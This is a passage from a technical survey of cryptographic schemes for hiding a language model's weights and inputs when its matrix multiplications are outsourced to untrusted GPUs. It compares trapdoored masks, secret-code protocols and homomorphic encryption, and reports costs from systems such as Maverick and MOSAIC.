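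The sparse matrix typically needs at least 100 non-zero entries per column. For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, this requires about 410,000 multiplications, plus one fast polynomial multiplication. Because H has extra structure, security now depends on ring-LPN, a less conservative assumption than ordinary LPN, although the known attacks on the two are about equally strong.

Benhamouda and colleagues also propose masks that take a number of steps proportional to n. These masks multiply several secret structured matrices, with public shuffles in between. The researchers call these designs speculative and leave a proper security analysis to later work.

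Braverman and colleagues pursue Sotiraki's older idea of building the mask from a short sequence of row operations, each adding a random multiple of one row to another. The list of operations is the trapdoor, because the secure hardware can apply the same steps to a vector's entries to multiply the vector by the mask.

A sequence short enough to save much work can't make the whole matrix statistically random. Braverman and colleagues instead prove the weaker result that any fixed set of entries becomes almost uniformly random after a number of steps proportional to the size of the set plus n log n, with a further term for the accuracy required. For one column of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an error of one in a million, their explicit bound is about 1.7 million steps, a tenth of the work of an ordinary multiplication. This rules out any attack that uses only a small set of entries chosen in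 advance.

The proof requires a field so large that, for n = 4,096, a single number in it would take about 2.4 billion bits, or 300 MB, compared with 24 bits in Slalom. And a real attacker can look at the whole matrix.

Braverman and colleagues conjecture that on the order of n log² n steps are enough to fool every efficient algorithm, in fields of any practical size, even if the operator knows which rows were combined at each step and only the multipliers are secret. They show that one natural attack, which looks for submatrices whose rank is too low, fails in large fields. They leave open whether other attacks that use the whole matrix could work.

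The table compares the masks for the square layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs.

| Mask | Multiplications to compute xU | Why it should look random |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 16.8 million | it is random |
| Thin product plus 20% noise | 6.6 million | LPN, counting only the simplest attack |
| Public fast matrix times secret sparse matrix | 410,000, plus a polynomial multiplication | ring-LPN |
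| Row operations | 280,000 times an unknown constant | conjecture |

Another advantage of row operations is that the secure hardware can undo them by running the list backwards. *Trapdoored Clifford Operators and Applications* (Hhan and Lee, 2026) achieves fast inverses under ring-LPN, answering a question Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had left open. Fast inverses would suit a designer who multiplies W by a secret matrix instead of adding one, though the product would still reveal the rank of W.

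### Input masks that cancel themselves

A weight mask with a trapdoor is not enough on a customer's device, because the secure hardware also needs a fresh input mask for every token and layer, and each input mask needs its own correction. Benhamouda and colleagues designed a protocol in which the input masks cancel without a correction, and the client keeps only a short secret key.

In a small example modulo 7, one output has the weights (3, 2) and x = (4, 6), so the right answer is 24 ≡ 3. The client picks two secret numbers, 2 and 5, and uses them to compute a third weight, 2 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 16 ≡ 2. The server's weights are now (3, 2, 2).

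Multiplying the vector (5, 2, 1) by these weights gives 15 + 4 + 2 = 21 ≡ 0, and every multiple of the vector also gives zero. The client appends a zero to x to get (4, 6, 0), then masks it by adding a random multiple of (5, 2, 1), such as 3 × (5, 2, 1) ≡ (1, 6, 3). The server receives (5, 5, 3) and computes 15 + 10 + 6 = 31 ≡ 3, which is the right answer without any unmasking.

In the full protocol, the client adds k extra weights to each output and draws its masks from a secret k-dimensional space. The same secret numbers work for all outputs. The extended weights and the space of masks are related as a code and its dual, hence the paper's title. Before uploading the extended weights, the client hides them by adding a trapdoored matrix. Online, it only has to correct for that matrix, and the trapdoor makes this fast.

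This first version isn't secure because all the masks lie in the same k-dimensional space, which an operator could detect after enough queries, much as Saini and colleagues did with recombined masks. The client therefore cuts each masked vector into blocks and multiplies every block by its own secret random number, which changes with each query. The server multiplies the blocks separately and returns one partial result per block for each output. The client divides each partial result by its block's secret number, then adds up the results for each output.

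For a layer with 10,000 inputs, Benhamouda and colleagues suggest 2,600 extra weights and 90 blocks of 140 numbers. The server then does about 1.25 times the work of an ordinary multiplication, and the best attack they know takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps. Even for layers with a few hundred inputs, the server's work can be less than twice the ordinary amount.

The partial results are a larger burden. With 4,096 outputs, 90 blocks produce 369,000 numbers, or about 1.5 MB at four bytes each, whereas Slalom's accelerator would return 16 kB. The problem is worse for narrow layers. With 1,024 inputs and the same server overhead, the client receives 214 partial results per output, so its work falls by less than a factor of five compared with doing the multiplication itself.

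The block trick depends on a new assumption, a variant of "learning subspace with noise", that an efficient attacker can't tell the rescaled blocks from random numbers, however many queries he sees. The current version of the paper, revised in August 2026, includes a slightly better attack and adjusted parameters. Benhamouda and colleagues also have a version based only on LPN, but it is much less efficient at practical sizes. Brehm and Resch (2026), in *Linear Time Encodable Binary Code Achieving GV Bound*, construct codes that would speed up the encoding, but their analysis covers only arithmetic modulo 2.

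### Encrypting the weights instead

Homomorphic encryption is the older way to let a server compute on data it can't read. The server adds and multiplies encrypted numbers, and only the holder of the key can decrypt the result. The owner could encrypt W once and reuse the encrypted copy for any number of queries. The secure hardware would encrypt each layer's input, decrypt the output and apply the non-linear step.

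Encrypted linear algebra has become much faster. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier method that took 3.8 seconds to multiply a 256 × 256 matrix by an encrypted 256 × 8 matrix, compared with about 20 microseconds without encryption. The paper's own method rewrites the encrypted product as a few ordinary matrix products, for which processors have highly optimised software. Multiplying two large encrypted square matrices this way takes 4 to 12 times as long as multiplying unencrypted ones in double precision. Language models normally use much lower precision, so the slowdown compared with ordinary inference would be greater.

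Generating text one token at a time mostly requires multiplying a matrix by a vector. When both are encrypted, the method of Bae and colleagues needs eight ordinary products. These can be larger than the original because the encryption has its own minimum dimension. With a dimension of 8,192, for example, the eight products for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer would take 18 times the original work. The protocol with secret codes takes about 1.25 times the original work, but it relies on a new subspace assumption that cryptographers have studied far less closely than ring learning with errors, the assumption behind homomorphic encryption.

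Memory is another obstacle. In *Terrazzo*, Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026) work with a recent encryption scheme that has built-in matrix multiplication. They report that a direct GPU implementation would need terabytes of memory even for small language models, so they redesigned it. Most research on encrypted inference also avoids the harder problem of hiding the weights. Bae and colleagues describe this research as encrypting the user's data but not the weights.

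### Running a language model

Merbaum and colleagues compare Maverick with MOSAIC, which hides the weights as well as the inputs. They tested both on Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, using NVIDIA H200 GPUs with fast direct links. Both systems have one trusted GPU. Maverick adds one untrusted GPU and MOSAIC adds three.

For each generated token, MOSAIC's trusted GPU worked for 43 milliseconds and its untrusted side for 479. Maverick's trusted GPU worked for 19 to 27 milliseconds, and Maverick generated tokens 10 to 12 times faster than MOSAIC overall. Hiding the weights accounts for only part of that gap, because Maverick prepared its input masks in advance, while MOSAIC made them during the request. The comparison also comes from Maverick's own developers. However, Maverick checks the GPU's answers, which MOSAIC does not.

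MOSAIC's trusted GPU could perhaps have done better by running the model alone. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, enough for all of the model's weights at 8 bits each, and can read them once in about 15 milliseconds. Generating a token for a single user would take roughly that long, since reading the weights is the slowest part. Outsourcing makes more sense when the trusted GPU serves many users at once or when the model is too large to fit in its memory.

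The masked weights also take up more space than the originals. At four bytes each, 72 billion of them need about 290 GB, slightly more than two H200s can hold. The accelerator has to read all of them for every token, so the extra size slows down answers.

Rounding to integers seems to be a smaller problem than earlier work suggested. Maverick keeps the error small by using a 31-bit modulus and choosing new scaling factors for every multiplication. Rounding changed perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama 4. MOSAIC adds random noise as part of its protection and has a small chance of producing a wrong result. Braverman and colleagues mention that Vaikuntanathan and Zamir have also proposed trapdoored matrices over the real numbers, but hiding a neural network's weights this way would still require masking real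 values without leaking their size.

As in Slalom, every token still requires a round trip for each masked multiplication, or for each group of multiplications that share an input. These round trips are tolerable between GPUs in one machine. Merbaum and colleagues say that Maverick's private mode is practical only over a low-latency connection, and the same applies to any scheme that hides the weights layer by layer.

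The assumptions are also new, and similar shortcuts have failed before. Merbaum and colleagues show that one version of *Slalom at the Carnival*, a recent scheme that derives fresh input masks from a reusable public structure, can leak information about the inputs despite its claimed privacy. Halevi, one of the designers of the protocol with secret codes, notes that it hides the stored data using only standard assumptions and relies on the newer one to protect the queries. An attack on the newer assumption would therefore leave the data in an encrypted database safe. But in a neural network, the queries are the activations. An operator who could recover them would have the inputs and outputs of successive layers, and could solve for the weights without breaking their mask.
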